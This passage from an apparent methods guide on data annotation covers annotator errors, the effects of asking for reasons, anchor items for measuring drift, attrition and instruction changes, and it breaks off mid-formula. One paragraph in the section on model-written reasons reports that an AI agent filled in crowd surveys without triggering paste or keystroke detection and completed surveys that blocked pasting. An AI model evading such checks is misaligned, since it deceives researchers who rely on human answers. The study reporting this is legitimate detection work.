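In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for separating mistakes from defensible differences between annotators. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a passage makes a statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Four annotators, one a researcher on the project and three students, labelled 500 items from a collection known for disagreement. They could give an item more than one label, and they explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and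 explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

In one item, the passage explains that low costs might let a newspaper charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints. The statement is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The table gives shortened explanations and each annotator's later verdict.

| Label | Author | Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
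|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | no | no | no | no |
| Neutral | 1 | The passage covers only how low the price may be | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral | 3 | The passage gives no maximum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contradiction | 2 | The passage gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | no | yes | yes |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still approves of their own explanation. Annotator 4 rejected their own explanation for entailment, so that label counts as an error. Contradiction also counts as an error because annotator 2 no longer accepted their own argument for it, although annotators 3 and 4 did. A majority vote among the other three annotators would have kept it. The rule keeps an unusual label that most annotators reject, as long as someone who chose it stands by their explanation, but it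 also removes a label that others would defend if nobody who chose it still does.

The annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and later approved 89% of their own. Counting each distinct label once per item, the 500 items had 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors by this rule. Items still averaged 1.5 labels each after the researchers removed the errors, which means that much of the disagreement remained after the annotators reviewed their own explanations.

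Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the items, but 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. The larger number presumably includes items where an annotator rejected their own explanation but the label was kept because someone else had given a better reason for it. The same thing could happen with the toxic comment. If C came to doubt his football theory, B's reason would still support the label "not toxic". A project should therefore store a verdict on each explanation as well as on each label.

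Agreement among annotators rose as the researchers filtered the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle annotators who choose several labels, was 0.35 at first, 0.50 for labels that their original annotators still approved of, and 0.69 for labels that most of the other annotators approved. Deleting labels that people reject leaves labels they accept, so some of this rise is automatic. The rise is therefore not independent evidence that the remaining labels are right.

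Explanations can also show when a quality check would exclude good annotators. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) included 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who gave a different label, but the new annotators disagreed about these items too and gave legitimate explanations for their labels.

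An annotator who rejects her own earlier explanation may have made a mistake, changed her mind, or found someone else's argument persuasive. Persuasion is a real possibility because annotators in the second round read everyone's reasons together. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a rationale written by a language model shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. A simple precaution is to have annotators judge their own explanations, and to lock those judgments before showing them the others.

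People also differ in how strictly they judge. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data and found that the four annotators differed greatly in how readily they approved explanations, but hardly at all in how often the explanations they wrote were approved. They estimate that a typical annotator would reject about 7% of her own explanations, a fairly strict one 21% and a fairly lenient one 2%. Some of the "errors" may therefore reflect high standards more than careless work, though four people are too few to measure such differences precisely.

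The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, or roughly 28 seconds per explanation, compared with 26 hours for the first round. At that rate, if three annotators each judged all three reasons for 2,000 disputed comments, they would make 18,000 judgements in 140 hours in total, which would cost £1,260 at £9 an hour.

A language model could reduce the number of explanations people need to review by choosing which ones they check. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to rate how well each explanation supported its label. Of the 100 labels it rated lowest, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random choice of 100. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' votes worked about as well, with 47 errors in the lowest 100. For each of the other 53, at least one annotator who had given the label still stood by it.

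### Whether asking changed the label

To isolate the effect of asking annotators for a reason, a study needs two groups that differ only in whether they have to give one. Kutlu and colleagues and *ER-Test* both used this design. Asking for a reason raised accuracy in the study by Kutlu and colleagues. It did not raise agreement in *ER-Test*, and a small repeat of that comparison with nine computer science students showed the same trend.

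An older experiment found that asking people for reasons can make their judgements worse. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students rate five strawberry jams. Ratings from students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of an expert panel, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people choose reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their judgement to fit. Similarly, annotators who have to explain their toxicity ratings could give more weight to a swear word than to a sneering tone.

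#### The AXLE experiment

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested a more elaborate intervention, AXLE, in which a chatbot interviews annotators about their lives before they start labelling. The 104 participants, recruited in the US and Canada through Prolific, each labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender, which gave 1,040 annotations of 30 posts. One post was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

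Sixty people had the interview and 44 did not. In each group, half had personal experience relevant to the topic, such as having migrated, according to Prolific's screening questions.

People in the interview group read a short story about a local dispute and answered up to five questions about how its themes related to their own experience. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account, which participants could reopen while labelling. All 104 participants then rated each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and wrote a reason of at least 50 words. They also rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt, a measure the researchers call identity resonance.

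Both groups wrote reasons, and the instructions invited both to mention their background. The experiment therefore measures what the interview added, but not the effect of asking for a reason.

| Measure | Interview | No interview | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 | .029 |
| Identity resonance | 3.35 | 2.94 | .041 |
| Entropy per post (bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 | .011 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 | not given |

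In the first two rows, each person contributes one average to the comparison. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the interview made no difference.

Entropy measures how widely the annotators' labels are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i. If everyone chooses the same label, entropy is 0 bits. An even split between two labels gives 1 bit, and an even split among all five gives 2.32 bits. The interview group's 2.05 bits correspond to an even split among about 4.1 labels, and the other group's 1.88 bits to an even split among about 3.7.

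Munir and colleagues conclude that the interview reminded participants of relevant experience, and that different people then reached different readings. They acknowledge that participants might instead have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect). But they argue that the rise in entropy is evidence against this, because pressure towards a shared reading should have raised agreement.

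That argument rules out only one kind of pressure. An annotator who has just discussed her upbringing with a chatbot can easily guess that the researchers want her labels to reflect it. People with different upbringings who act on that guess will give more varied labels and report higher resonance. An interview of equal length about an unrelated subject would have been a better control than no interview.

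Entropy can also rise without opinions becoming more varied. Without the interview, 23.2% of labels were "not harmful" and 9.5% were "clearly harmful". With it, each category made up 17.3%. If everyone had become slightly harsher, more labels would have fallen into the rarely used "clearly harmful" category, which could have raised entropy.

The six posts about gender alone give the best evidence against this simpler explanation. Their average harm rating barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Ratings apparently moved both up and down, but only 12 people in each group labelled these posts.

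The groups also had different mixes of topics, with immigration accounting for 60% of the interview group but only 45% of the other group. Immigration had 56 of the 104 participants because the researchers ran it first and used it to refine the interview. People found posts about immigration relevant even without an interview, so the imbalance slightly inflates the overall gap in resonance. Calculated from the published averages, the gap is 0.10 for immigration and 0.66 for the other two topics combined. With the same mix of topics in both groups, the overall gap would be about 0.36 instead of 0.41. The harm result depends less on the topic, with gaps of roughly 0.34 for immigration and 0.37 for the other topics.

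The fall in agreement depends on the smaller samples, religion and gender, which each had 12 annotators per group, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect. Alpha fell from 0.103 to 0.001 for religion and from 0.130 to 0.031 for gender, but rose slightly for immigration, from 0.082 to 0.096. The two main p-values are also weak, since neither is below the .025 that a standard correction for testing both harm and resonance would require.

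Finally, the researchers wrote the posts for the study and kept only those they expected people with relevant experience to read differently. Munir and colleagues therefore describe the effects as an upper bound. An ordinary comment file would contain many insults that nearly everyone reads the same way. The results make it plausible that an interview changes labels on unusually ambiguous posts, but a client could not use these results to predict how many labels would change in its own data.

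The interview changed annotators' reasons more clearly than their labels. In a sample of 240 reasons from 24 people, 51% of those from the interview group drew on the writer's own experience, group membership or familiarity with such rhetoric, compared with 21% from the other group. But a model wrote the first-person accounts that annotators consulted, and five of the 12 accounts that the researchers checked contained at least one statement that the participant's answers did not support.

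### Reasons written for approval

Annotators often write for whoever approves their pay. If C expects the client to reject unusual answers, he may leave out his football theory and copy a phrase from the guidelines. The copied reason will usually fit the label, so checking whether it supports the label won't show that he had a different one. Warning signs are wording taken from the guidelines and few details from the item.

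Repetition is another sign. The researchers closely examined the reasons given by 12 people from AXLE's interview group, and two of them ended all ten of their reasons with the same sentence. They may have believed it, but it gives no information about any particular post. Clients can reduce the pressure by promising that pay will not depend on the content of a reason, and by giving the reasons to a reader who cannot reject work.

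### Reasons written by language models

Requiring annotators to give reasons discourages random clicking only if inventing a convincing reason takes effort. McDonnell and colleagues could assume this in 2016, but a language model can now write a convincing reason for any label within seconds.

Estimates of how often crowd workers use AI to write their answers vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open question. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. With about 50 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the platforms clearly differ. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely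 related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin cite earlier estimates of AI use ranging from about a third to nearly half among Mechanical Turk workers writing summaries.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by models. This figure doesn't measure how many answers models wrote, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond.

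The main danger of model-written reasons in a dataset is that they distort the range of views. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the flagged answers had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest. They typically covered four themes instead of one and resembled each other more closely. An analyst counting themes would therefore give extra weight to considerations that perhaps no annotator had in mind.

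The countermeasures help only up to a point:

- Asking people not to use AI costs almost nothing. On Prolific, the share of flagged participants fell from 8% to zero when Xu and Malkin did this, but that was a difference of only four people and could be chance.
- Blocking paste can damage the data. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.
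- Asking whether someone used AI catches only those who admit it. Nobody on Prolific did, including the people whom the paste records had flagged.
- Screening out fast answers may miss the problem. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for everyone else, although this difference was not statistically significant. Yet 28 of the 44 researchers in the other survey had treated unusual speed as a sign of AI use.

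Recording when people paste text is more useful, provided the project tells annotators about it. But it cannot distinguish a reason that a model invented from one that an annotator wrote and then had a model correct. It will also miss some agents, which are programs that fill in the form by themselves. When Xu and Malkin tested three agents in February 2026, Claude entered text without producing paste events or ordinary keystrokes, and it completed 18 of 30 surveys that blocked pasting. It refused to complete any of the 30 surveys that included a request to answer without AI. Anyone relying on such refusals should repeat the test with current agents.

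Even a good detector of model-written text will flag some reasons that people wrote themselves. Suppose models wrote 8% of 1,500 reasons, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 96 model-written reasons and 69 human-written ones. That is accurate enough to justify repeating an analysis without the flagged reasons, but not to justify withholding annotators' pay. Projects can make cheating less tempting by asking for one sentence instead of 50 words and letting annotators write in their strongest language.

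### Checks to run on a sample

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Change the words an annotator cited and show the item to new annotators | The labels stay the same |
| Hide the label and ask a reader which label the reason supports | The reader cannot tell, or picks the other label |
| Ask annotators to judge their own reasons a month later, before they see anyone else's | They reject many of them, or one strict person accounts for most rejections |
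| Ask only a random half of the annotators for reasons | The two halves use the labels in different proportions |
| Search each annotator's reasons for repeated sentences and phrases from the guidelines | The same sentence appears under unrelated items |
| Compare pasted reasons with typed ones | Pasted reasons are longer, more alike and concentrated on one platform or vendor |

The check with two halves needs the most data. If each half supplies 1,500 labels and about a fifth of them are "toxic", a difference of less than three percentage points between the halves could easily be chance. The margin is wider if a few people supply most of the labels. The project should assign annotators, not comments, to the two halves, because someone who has just explained twenty labels may read the next comment differently even if they aren't asked to explain that one.

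## Planning a project that can measure change over time

Annotator A gave two nearly identical comments different labels five weeks apart, but the rules changed in between, so the client cannot tell whether her view changed too. To measure change, a project has to show the same person the same item again and record what else happened in the meantime.

### Why a long project is not enough

In most projects an annotator sees each item once, however long the work goes on. If the share of "toxic" labels rises from 10% in week one to 15% in week six, the annotators may have become stricter, the comments may have become nastier, the client may have widened the definition of "toxic", or stricter annotators may have joined.

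The items often change because researchers improve how they select them. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) had annotators look for qualities such as compassion and curiosity in comments from news sites. They sent the comments in three batches and adjusted the selection as they went, for instance by dropping comments that contained "Trudeau" or "Canada". They calculated agreement every week, and it fell for some qualities when a batch contained more toxic comments, because those comments showed little compassion.

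A new annotator can have an even larger effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, a new annotator worked with two returning ones, and agreement fell to 39%. The new annotator saw stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Without identifiers for each annotator, a reader could mistake the drop for a decline in everyone's consistency.

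### How often people repeat their own labels

Intra-annotator agreement measures how consistently one annotator labels the same items at different times. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues searched a collection of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it. More than half of these were about machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out how long annotators waited before relabelling items, and in most of the others, they did so within a single session.

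Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test on Prolific, with two weeks between rounds. They took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people completed both rounds of all four tasks.

| Task | Agreement with other annotators | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
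| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference between sentences | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

About a quarter of the labels changed within two weeks, including labels for the supposedly objective language tasks. The items were unusually contentious, so labels for ordinary data should be more stable. But Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found similar consistency over a comparable gap in an earlier study of hate speech, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports an average alpha of only 0.44 between annotators' first and repeated labels.

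Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain disagreements by combining the two kinds of agreement. If annotator A always calls a comment toxic and annotator B never does, they probably hold different views. If both keep changing their labels, the comment may be ambiguous or the annotators careless. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They struggled to agree, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and their final categories did not match the patterns of agreement. Repeated labels can therefore show that A and B are each consistent, but the project still needs their reasons to explain why they differ.

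### An Estonian dataset, four months later

For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) paid three annotators to rate how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of the three rated 250 of the texts again. For 220 of these, one annotator's original score had differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two.

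The two annotators' new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, compared with less than 0.25 for the same texts in the first round. Each annotator's new scores correlated less well with their own earlier scores, at 0.58 and 0.42. Both annotators seem to have changed their minds and moved towards a shared view.

The selection of texts offers a simpler explanation. A text that somebody had accidentally given an odd score was more likely to be among the 220, and a second score for such a text will usually be less odd. This regression to the mean raises agreement even if nobody's view has changed. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators had a correlation of 0.63 in the first round, so 0.68 may only be a return to normal. The comparison is rough because a correlation also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Gailit and colleagues included 30 texts with low or moderate disagreement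 as controls, but a larger random sample would have shown how much scores usually move in four months.

### Setting up the project

A project that wants to measure change needs the following from its first day:

1. **A lasting pseudonym for each annotator.** Gailit and colleagues asked people to enter a name or pseudonym with each batch, and replaced it with a random identifier in the published data. A code assigned by the software is safer, since people forget what they typed.
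2. **A timestamp for every label**, including labels that the annotator later changes.
3. **Numbered instructions.** Each label carries the number of the version the annotator was using, and the project keeps the full text of every version.
4. **Random order.** One of the Estonian annotators felt that after several subjective texts in a row they began to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. The software should shuffle the items separately for each person and each round, and save the order.
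5. **Hidden anchor items.** An anchor item is one that the same annotator sees again later. It should return under a new identifier, mixed in with new items.
6. **A fixed interval** between the two showings, chosen before the work starts.
7. **A dated log** of training, meetings, feedback from reviewers and outside events that could affect the labels. It should also cover working conditions. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues raised one group's pay from $15 to $18 an hour after a few weeks and its minimum speed from 30 to 40 comments an hour. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a university calendar helped explain why agreement had fallen.

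### How many anchor items

The number of anchor items depends on what the project is meant to detect. Estimating how often someone repeats a label takes fewer items than showing that their labels have shifted in one direction. The hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the difference. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in natural language processing (NLP) papers as annoying, legitimate or "unsure". They worked in two batches, and in each batch the software showed each person 40 early items again later.

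| Result for 80 repeats | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 61 | 67 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Other changes, mostly between "legitimate" and "unsure" | 12 | 11 |

The first annotator kept 76% of the labels and the second 84%. To find out whether either had become more easily annoyed, Zamaraeva and colleagues used the exact McNemar test. This test ignores every item that did not cross the line between "annoying" and the other labels. If an annotator is inconsistent but has not drifted, a change into "annoying" is as likely as a change out of it, so each change is like a coin toss. With n changes, of which k went in the less common direction, the p-value is:

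p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i changes out of n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The first annotator had seven changes, split 4 to 3, so p = 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) / 128 = 1. The second had two changes, both in the same direction, so p = 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

Neither result shows that the annotators didn't drift. Two changes can never give a p-value below 0.5, and it takes at least six changes, all in the same direction, to get below 0.05. Even with 15 changes, a single label can decide whether the result looks significant, because a split of 12 to 3 gives p = 0.035 but 11 to 4 gives 0.12.

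Suppose annotator A is drifting and 70% of her changes are towards "toxic". The project would need about 50 changed labels to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this. If she changes a quarter of her labels, as people did in the test by Abercrombie and colleagues, the project needs 200 anchor items. If she changes a tenth, it needs 500. At the nine seconds a label and £9 an hour used earlier to estimate the cost of reasons, 200 repeats take half an hour and cost only £4.50 per annotator.

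A project with many annotators can use fewer anchor items per person if it tests for drift across the group. That test should count each person's overall shift once instead of pooling all the changes, because 15 changes by one person may have a single cause. Any project should publish the number of repeats, the number of unchanged labels and the number of changes in each direction. The McNemar test detects only a net shift, so an annotator who changes 30 labels to "toxic" and 30 from it gets a p-value of 1 even though 60 labels changed.

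### Which items, and how long a gap

Most of the anchor items should be a random sample, so that the results apply to the whole dataset. But when a label is rare, a random sample will produce few changes involving it, as happened with "annoying". The project can add a second set of borderline items, such as comments that divided the annotators in a pilot, and analyse it separately.

An annotator's first label should not determine which items she sees again. If all of these anchor items are comments she first labelled toxic, she can only change towards "not toxic", and the McNemar test will show drift even if she is merely inconsistent.

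In some projects, the same text recurs in the material, so annotators label it more than once without being asked to. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents and encountered the same formulas again weeks or months later. The paper warns that stock phrases are the easiest to treat consistently, so the resulting consistency figures are an upper limit for the whole collection.

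The gap between rounds has to be long enough for annotators to forget their first answers, but the longer it is, the more people will leave and the more events could explain a change. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that compared different gaps, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. Consistency fell as the gap grew in both studies, so no particular gap gives an annotator's "true" consistency. After four months, the Estonian annotators recognised some texts, including a story about a house fire, but did not remember their scores. Two weeks is probably enough for ordinary comments, and striking ones need longer.

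A project that lasts a season can repeat items at several intervals. It could show annotators 600 anchor items in the first week, then repeat a random third after two weeks, another third after six and the rest after twelve. No annotator sees an item more than twice, and the items repeated after two weeks give an estimate of ordinary inconsistency. If 20% of labels change after two weeks and 22% after twelve, there is little sign that annotators' views have changed, although the two-week figure may be too low because annotators remember some of their answers.

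The anchor items also have to be repeated across the period of interest. Zamaraeva and colleagues' second annotator labelled two batches on different days, and found 5.6% of recent uses annoying in the first and 10.0% in the second. Each set of repeats fell within a single batch, so the repeats cannot show whether the annotator would have found the same sentence more annoying on the later day.

Different parts of an annotation can change at different rates. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between the rounds, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity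 with them does not explain the changes. Some changes were small, such as the same function starting one step earlier or later, but kappa counts these as full disagreements. A project that collects highlighted words should likewise compare the highlights separately from the labels.

Shvets also suggests that unusually stable labels could be a sign that a language model produced them, because the three models in the study repeated their labels more consistently than the expert did. A comparison with one expert is far too little evidence for accusing an annotator of cheating.

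### What to tell annotators and what to ask them

Experienced crowd workers may mistake a repeated item for an attention check, since many projects use repeats that way. A worker who fears losing pay may keep notes and copy the earlier answer, which would hide any change. Telling people to expect their answers to change could itself cause changes. A neutral notice at the start avoids both problems. It should say that some comments will appear more than once, that pay does not depend on giving the same answer, and that annotators should judge each comment as they see it now. It should not say which comments will return or when.

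Gailit and colleagues told their annotators that they wanted to see how ratings might differ after four months, but not that most of the texts had caused disagreement. Leaving this out kept the annotators from looking for whatever had made the texts difficult, though knowing the study's purpose may have encouraged them to expect a difference.

Asking annotators for a new reason each time they see the same item can reveal a change that the label doesn't show. In the Estonian project, the instructions discouraged annotators from explaining their scores, so that they would judge each text as a whole. The researchers later found no clear pattern in the most disputed texts. Interviews suggested possible influences, such as the order of the texts, but the annotators could not explain scores they no longer remembered.

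Asking annotators for a reason can affect the label they give, so a project should ask at both showings of an item or at neither. To save money, it could ask for reasons on only a random half of the anchor items. If writing a sentence takes 45 seconds, asking for reasons on 100 of the 200 repeats would add 75 minutes and £11.25 per annotator. Asking at the first showing would add the same again.

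When an annotator labels an item again, she should give her new label and reason without seeing the old ones. Once she has saved them, the software can show her the earlier answer and ask whether she has changed her mind, made a mistake or finds both labels defensible. Because she is judging afterwards, she may be wrong about the cause. The item can't serve as an anchor for her again, because she has been reminded of her earlier answer.

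### Annotators who leave

Long projects lose many of their annotators. In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 14 of the 30 people who began the first task did not finish the study. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourcing, cites dropout rates of 50% to 80% in studies that ask crowd workers to return. At those rates, a project that wants 20 people at the end would need to recruit between 40 and 100.

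The people who leave may also label differently from those who stay. Suppose five annotators mark 10% of comments toxic and another five mark 30%. If the second group leaves, the average falls from 20% to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. The project should therefore measure change only among people who labelled the anchor items both times. It should also compare the first labels of the people who left with the first labels of everyone else, and publish both sets.

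In the Estonian study, the annotator who did not return had given 625 of the 1,000 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100. The other two did not share this habit, so their second scores do not measure how stable such extreme judgements are.

Paying annotators for each round as they complete it, with a bonus for returning, should keep more of them without pressuring anyone who finds the material upsetting to stay. An annotator who gives notice could judge the remaining anchor items on her last day, if the project records the shorter gap between rounds. A replacement needs a new pseudonym and should label the same anchor items, so that researchers can compare the two people's labels.

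### When the instructions change

When annotators talk to each other, they often improve the definitions they work with. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues hired seven people in the US for ten weeks and split them into two groups. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, where annotators tried out the definitions on examples and the researchers revised the wording in response. After training, the researchers kept the definitions fixed but met each group every week to discuss difficult comments.

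Agreement was higher than in an earlier project that used isolated crowd workers. Krippendorff's alpha was higher by an average of 0.25 across the five qualities that both projects covered, and for curiosity it was 0.63, compared with 0.19 in the earlier project. The comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the two projects also used different people and working conditions. People who discuss their labels every week also tend to converge, whether or not their shared reading is better.

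The meetings also made early and late labels harder to compare. Annotators were still finding new problems with the definitions weeks into the work, and one reported that the definitions "had to be devised by annotators as the project went on". The official wording had not changed since training, so a version number based on it would have been the same for every label. A project with regular meetings should write down each interpretation the annotators agree on and give it a new version number. If groups meet separately, each group needs its own version numbers, since they may settle the same question differently.

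Version numbers let a reader separate labels made under different rules. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) changed their guidelines after a pilot in which many annotators had marked pornographic tweets as hateful. They released the 4,668 pilot tweets and 4,999 labelled under the final design, but analysed only the second group. This keeps the analysis consistent, but no tweet appears in both groups, so a reader cannot measure how much the new guidelines changed the labels.

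That measurement is possible with a bridging set, a sample of items that annotators labelled under the old rules and label again under the new ones. In the toxicity project, suppose one annotator relabels 200 randomly chosen comments after the client adds its rule about hostile generalisations. She changes 30 labels to "toxic" and 8 from "toxic" to another label, which gives a p-value below 0.001. Before the client added the rule, she had relabelled 200 comments after a similar gap and changed 9 labels to "toxic" and 8 from it.

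The ordinary repeats show how much her labels vary without a new rule, so the rule probably accounts for most of the difference, unless something else happened in the same week. Her share of toxic labels rose by 22 in 200, or 11 percentage points. If her toxic share in the new data is also about 11 points higher than before, the comments have probably not become more toxic.

The project's aim determines what to do with the old labels. A client that wants one consistent policy should have annotators relabel every earlier comment that the new rule could affect, while keeping the original labels in the record. A descriptive project can leave the old labels unchanged and publish the bridging set, so that others can judge how comparable the two periods are. If the rule covers only a rare kind of comment, a random sample of 200 may contain hardly any. The project then needs a second bridging set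 containing only that kind, and it should not use its result to estimate the effect on the whole dataset.

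## Telling a change of view from fatigue, learning and new instructions

Anchor items can show that annotator A now marks more comments toxic than she did in week one, but not why. She may have come to see insults differently, understand the task better, or be tired. The client needs to know which, because the dataset should include considered changes of view but probably not labels that result from fatigue.

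### Seven explanations and their traces

| Explanation | Pattern in the labels | Records that help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Changes mostly in one direction, on one kind of item, that last after a rest | New reasons that differ from the old ones |
| Learning | Many changes early in the work and few later | Training dates, more specific reasons, shorter times |
| Fatigue | More mistakes late in a session and fewer after a break | Timestamps, items with known answers |
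| Random inconsistency | Changes in both directions, even after a short gap | Repeats after a few days or weeks |
| New instructions | A jump on one date, for everyone, on items the new rule covers | Version numbers, a bridging set |
| Different items | A shift in the overall share of a label, but not on anchor items | A log of how the project selected items |
| Events in the world | A shift by many people at once, mostly on related items | A dated log of events |

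The pattern of a change over time is often the easiest clue to its cause. In the study of "rather than" in NLP papers, the second annotator found more uses annoying in the second batch than in the first. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that this annotator's rate was flat within each batch, so steady fatigue or gradual learning is an unlikely cause. The team had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, and that analysis may have affected the annotator's judgement. The first annotator's rate settled after the first fifth of the work, which looks more like getting used to the task.

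Knowing who else changed their labels also helps. When all the annotators converge right after a feedback session, the session is a more plausible cause than several independent changes of opinion. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew Myanmar's politics labelled 100 posts a day for four days and gave each other feedback. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%.

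New instructions can change the available labels as well as their definitions. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, had people label anti-autistic language under several schemes with different numbers of categories. To compare agreement between the schemes, Rizvi first converted every answer to "ableist" or "not ableist". Without this step, researchers could mistake the effect of an extra category for a change in the annotators.

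The client's new rule is the most obvious explanation for A's change, because it covers exactly this kind of comment. But the reason she gave was her own experience of the phrase "you people", which she presumably also had in week one. If she had also begun to label comments the rule doesn't cover as toxic more often, the rule could not be the whole explanation.

### Falling agreement in the Setswana project

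For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three undergraduates labelled 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. They labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked separately through seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

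Free-marginal kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. The figure for the whole dataset, 0.76, does not show this decline.

The researchers tested several explanations and found the clearest pattern in the time between the first and last annotators' labels for the same tweet. The last column below converts kappa back into plain agreement, counting all five labels.

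| Time between labels | Tweets | Kappa | Pairs of labels that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

The researchers recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in an online session. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. Because the gap grew as the project went on, the table can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of anything else that changed between March and May. The researchers suggest that university deadlines made the students spread out their work, but the same deadlines could also have made them careless.

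If one student labels a tweet on Monday and another labels it on Friday, the delay should add disagreement only if something that affects their judgement changes in between. The table doesn't show agreement declining steadily as the gap grows, since tweets with gaps of several hours have the same kappa as tweets with gaps of several minutes. Only the tweets whose three labels all arrived within a minute differ from the rest.

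The students typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet. They stayed within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets, so they must have started together and kept pace, probably working side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. Some of the 98% agreement may come from conversation, and a client that copied the arrangement could raise its kappa without getting better labels.

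The four time categories also seem to leave something out. If they captured everything that mattered, no batch would score below 0.65, the lowest of the four category scores, which was for tweets with gaps of over a day. But the seventh batch scored 0.60. Scores may be lower after a gap of three weeks than after one of two days, or the students may have changed by the seventh batch. A better test would compare short and long gaps within the same batch, which anyone can do because the researchers released the timestamps.

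#### Runs of identical labels

The researchers also looked for "autopilot" labelling, in which a tired annotator repeatedly gives the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. The researchers suggest a discussion or a rest when the average passes 1.8.

But an attentive annotator produces runs too, and they get longer when one label is common. If the tweets come in random order, the expected average is:

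average run = 1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

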